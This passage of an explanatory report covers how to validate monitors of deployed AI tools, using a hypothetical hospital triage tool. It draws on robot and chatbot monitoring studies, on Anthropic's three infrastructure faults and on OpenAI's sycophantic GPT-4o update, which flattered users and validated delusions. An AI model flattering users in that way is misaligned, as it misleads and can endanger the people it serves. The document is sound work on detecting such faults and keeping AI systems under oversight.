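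Warnings had little visible effect. When participants trusted the system more than its score justified and saw only a standard message asking them to check the output, their trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. A hospital's banner about an update may likewise not change what doctors do. The study is a reason to include both doctors who react to a fault and doctors who don't in a simulation of the triage tool, but the proportions can't be estimated from 15 people doing artificial tasks.

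### A sycophantic update

Real deployments show faults that no experimenter planned. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

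The company began withdrawing the update three days later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints that the model was too agreeable and even supported delusions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, in particular by giving users' "thumbs up" clicks too much weight in training. A check based on the same clicks would probably have missed the problem, however often it counted them, because a more flattering model can earn more of them.

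In a simulation, this would be an update that improves performance on one requirement and harms it on another. A trustworthiness profile that measured only user approval would miss the harm, but adding a measure of how often the model agrees with a user's false statements might reveal it.

### Three overlapping faults

In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse, although the models themselves had not changed. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models.

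| Fault | Start | Models and extent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| A server setting corrupted some output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

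Anthropic normally used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released changes to a small group of users first. These checks missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users began to complain in early August, but at first their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August, the complaints had persisted enough that the company opened an investigation.

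A fault like the first is hard to detect by sampling when it affects few requests. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, overall accuracy falls to 89.84%, and a single check with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 300,000 randomly chosen answers for a 90% chance of detecting the fall. If 16% of requests go there, about 840 answers are enough. These accuracy figures are invented because Anthropic did not publish any, but other figures would also require a far larger sample at 0.8% than at 16%.

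The faults resemble shocks but are less simple than those in the 26-week trace. The routing fault started small and then grew on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. By then, two other faults had started. A generator that draws independent shocks can produce overlapping faults, but it needs an extra rule to make an ordinary change worsen an existing fault.

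In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug, and the workaround happened to hide the bug too. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the bug. An update can therefore fix one fault and expose another. The bug also came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on, so investigating the fault could change its behaviour. This differs from the earlier concern that doctors and language models might behave differently when they notice a test.

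Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. This would catch a routing fault better than testing a separate copy of the model, because requests to the copy might never pass through the faulty routing. The company has also added a test for unexpected characters, such as Thai text in an English answer.

Both companies wrote their own accounts, and outsiders can't check the reported shares of traffic affected. The two cases also can't show how often monitors miss faults, because outsiders mostly hear about those that somebody noticed.

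### Fixing the monitor before the test

In a validation study of the triage tool's monitor, the hospital would first settle in writing the trustworthiness profile, the schedule, the alarm rule, and how to handle missing data and updates. It would also define what counts as a detection, such as an alarm within four weeks of a change. An auditor would take a dated copy before anyone ran the monitor on the test data. Otherwise the provider could adjust an alarm limit until the monitor caught the known faults, which would make the test circular.

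Jadhav and colleagues kept a time-stamped record of their plans and of when they first opened each result. They disclose that, for one of the four robot models, they entered the plan about two hours after seeing the result. They kept the record in a private repository and promise to release it. Until then, outsiders have to take the dates on trust, which an independent auditor would make unnecessary.

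Their main simulated test also shows why the exact criterion matters. The learning monitor beat the frozen one with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.026, which met the standard they had set in advance. But the two-sided 95% interval for the improvement ran from just below zero to 0.063. A researcher who chose between these criteria after seeing the result could call it either a success or a failure.

The hospital should also count alarms in four-week periods when nothing is known to have changed, because frequent alarms will coincide with some faults by chance. If the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of the periods after a fault and in 75% of the ordinary periods, it is barely detecting faults.

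### Replaying old records

The fixed monitor can then run on the hospital's past data, in date order. This takes days instead of years, and it can include every scanner upgrade and model update that the hospital still has records of. Someone who hasn't seen the monitor's alarms should compile the list of events from maintenance logs, release notes and staff rotas. A list based only on complaints would over-represent the faults people notice most easily.

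Even a well-documented event can have several dates. The routing fault at Anthropic began on 5 August and got much worse on 29 August. The fix came on 4 September but did not reach every platform until 18 September, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September. An alarm on 20 August would be 15 days late if the fault is dated to 5 August, but nine days early if it is dated to 29 August. The study plan has to specify which date to use before anyone sees the alarms.

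The recorded length of a fault also depends on how quickly someone noticed it. The sycophantic update was fully live for only a few days because users complained quickly. Without those complaints, a weekly or monthly check might have had more chances to catch it. Designers who base a simulation's fault lengths on incident logs are therefore partly copying how well people detected faults in the past.

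The monitor must receive only the information that was available at the time. If a patient's outcome arrived 13 weeks after the scan, the replay must withhold it until then. This is easy to get wrong. The robot monitor uses the elapsed share of a task's maximum time as an input, and for the real recordings the researchers took that maximum from the longest recorded run, which a monitor in live use would not know in advance. Removing the time input changed the result by only 0.001, so the effect was small in this case.

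The hospital should also confirm that the replay reproduces what the tool did. Jadhav and colleagues reran each robot's model on the recorded images and used a task only if the median difference between the recalculated and original movements was at most two degrees. They excluded two models that failed this check. The hospital could do the same for the triage tool by running old scans through the old version and comparing its recommendations with those in the patient records. This is impossible if the provider has deleted that version.

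A replay works well for testing a monitor that only watches, but it can't show what would have happened if someone had acted on an alarm.

### Running beside the live tool

Next, the monitor would run alongside the live tool without showing its alarms to the staff. This would reveal problems that old records may hide, such as late data, missing fields and a monitor that stops working when the network does. The alarms would stay hidden because doctors who saw one might start to overrule the tool, which would change the outcomes used to judge the alarm. Jadhav and colleagues point out a similar problem for robots, since stopping an attempt hides whether it would have failed.

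A silent period could harm patients if the monitor detects a serious fault and nobody acts. An independent clinician should therefore see the alarms and have the authority to end it. The study plan would state when to do so, and the researchers would count that event like any other.

The silent period can't show whether alarms help, because nobody responds to them. The chatbot experiment suggests this is a serious gap, since its standard warning mostly left people's trust scores unchanged. After the silent period, each hospital could start showing alarms to staff on a randomly chosen date, so that during the rollout some hospitals have them and others don't. The researchers could then compare how quickly hospitals with and without alarms correct a fault, and how many patients receive the wrong recommendation before they do.

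### Who decides what was correct

The people who judge outcomes should have no stake in the result. For the triage tool, two neurologists could review each sampled case without seeing the tool's recommendation, and a third could decide when they disagree. None of them should know whether the monitor raised an alarm that week, because reviewers who expect errors tend to find more.

Mistakes by the reviewers still affect the measured accuracy. Suppose the answer is simply whether the patient needed a transfer, and the reviewers are wrong in a random share $\varepsilon$ of cases. If the tool's true accuracy is $q$, its measured accuracy will on average be

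$$q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon.$$

With $q = 0.92$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the measured accuracy is 0.878, so a tool at level 3 in the earlier example would look like a tool at level 2. If the true accuracy falls by four percentage points to 0.88, the measured accuracy falls by 3.6 points to 0.842. A monitor that tracks changes from its own baseline therefore loses a little sensitivity, while one with a fixed limit of 0.90 would raise an alarm about a sound tool. The researchers should publish how often the two neurologists disagreed and repeat the analysis without the disputed cases.

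Other people should decide whether the tool itself had changed. An alarm with no matching entry in the maintenance log could be false or the first sign of a fault that nobody recorded, so the hospital has to investigate each one. The study should count alarms separately when the investigation is inconclusive, and report the false alarm rate with and without them.

This work is still needed when faults are injected. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* describes an experiment in which researchers added noise to a system's data and compared a data-quality score with the system's prediction errors. The score fell as the errors rose, with a correlation of −0.95. As the review notes, this shows that the score tracked the errors in that experiment, but not that it measures the trustworthiness of the whole system.

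### Other sites and later versions

A monitor that works at one hospital may fail at another with different scanners and patients. In the robot study, monitor performance varied widely even within one simulator. A monitor that looked for unusual internal activity ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on one set of tasks (0.81 compared with 0.70) but worse on another (0.66 compared with 0.71).

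The same fault can also differ in size between sites. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers reached 16% in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A customer who tested a monitor only on Vertex AI would have had almost no chance to learn whether it could detect this fault. The researchers should therefore publish results for each site as well as the average, and include at least a few sites that the monitor's designers have never worked with.

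*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on safe robots, argues against presuming that evidence still holds after a material change to the system. An update can break the monitor as well as the tool. On the recorded robot runs, the frozen monitor was on average worse at ranking failures after a switch, although its score hardly changed for one of the four models.

A hospital can't repeat the whole study after every update, so it needs a rule for when to repeat it. It could rerun the replay on stored scans after each update, and start a new silent period only if the monitor's alarms change noticeably or the provider has replaced the model. But a rule based only on model updates would have missed Anthropic's change of 29 August, which the company describes as routine. A short automatic check after every change to the surrounding systems would cover such cases.

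### How many events a study needs

The number of separate faults determines how precisely a study can estimate a monitor's detection rate. A hospital that collects 10,000 readings during three faults still has only three chances to see whether the monitor detects a fault.

If the true detection rate is $p$, the number of independent events needed to estimate it to within a margin $w$, with 95% confidence, is about

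$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

For a detection rate of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 61.5, so the study needs 62 events. The earlier figure of around 100 is for a detection rate of 50%. Halving the margin to five points would quadruple the number of events required.

A perfect record in a small study is weaker evidence than it looks. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of faults, its chance of catching $n$ in a row is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

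$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Events, all detected | Miss rate still plausible (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A monitor that catches ten faults out of ten could therefore still miss about one in four. Willison reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch. A monitor that judged the effect of all five correctly could still have an error rate of 45%.

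The formulas assume that the events are independent. If a manufacturer sends the same faulty firmware to 20 hospitals on the same day, the study has closer to one event than to 20. Faults at one hospital may also be alike, because they involve the same scanners and staff. With $k$ events per hospital and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, the study needs about $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times as many events. With five events per hospital and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the required number rises from 62 to 136, or about 28 hospitals.

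False alarms need a separate calculation, based on periods without a fault. If 10% of 26-week periods without a fault include a false alarm, the study would need about 139 such periods to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Twenty hospitals would take about three and a half years to provide them, even if no fault interrupted any period.

### Rare events and private logs

At the triage tool's rate of one scanner upgrade in eight months, a single hospital would need about 41 years to collect 62 upgrades, and 20 hospitals would need about two years if their upgrades were independent. The tool will probably change during those two years, so the later upgrades may test the monitor on a different version of the tool. Replaying old records from many hospitals can shorten the wait.

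Researchers could also add planned faults. They might send blurred copies of real scans to a second copy of the tool, so that no patient receives a recommendation based on them. This would test the monitor with real patients' data, but the researchers would still choose the blur and its timing. They should report detection of planned and unplanned faults separately, because only the unplanned faults are real events. The rarest and most serious faults may never occur during a study. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that physical tests cover only some situations for a limited time.

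Patient records and private conversations are difficult to share. Anthropic says that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, and that this made the faults harder to reproduce. Such controls protect users, but they can bias a validation study, because if researchers see only the conversations that users complain about, they will learn little about errors that users didn't notice.

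One solution is for each hospital to run the same fixed monitoring program on its own computers and share only the alarms, dates and counts. Auditors would need to check these summaries, perhaps by visiting a few hospitals and reviewing randomly chosen cases there.

Logs can also be wrong. In the chatbot experiment, one session's log showed the alarm limit as zero throughout, and three others showed the limit for a different type of task. Ding and colleagues could recalculate the alarms because they had also stored the two scores at every step. A hospital that stores only the final level and the alarm could not make that correction, so it should keep the original measurements, the tool's version and the monitor's settings together.
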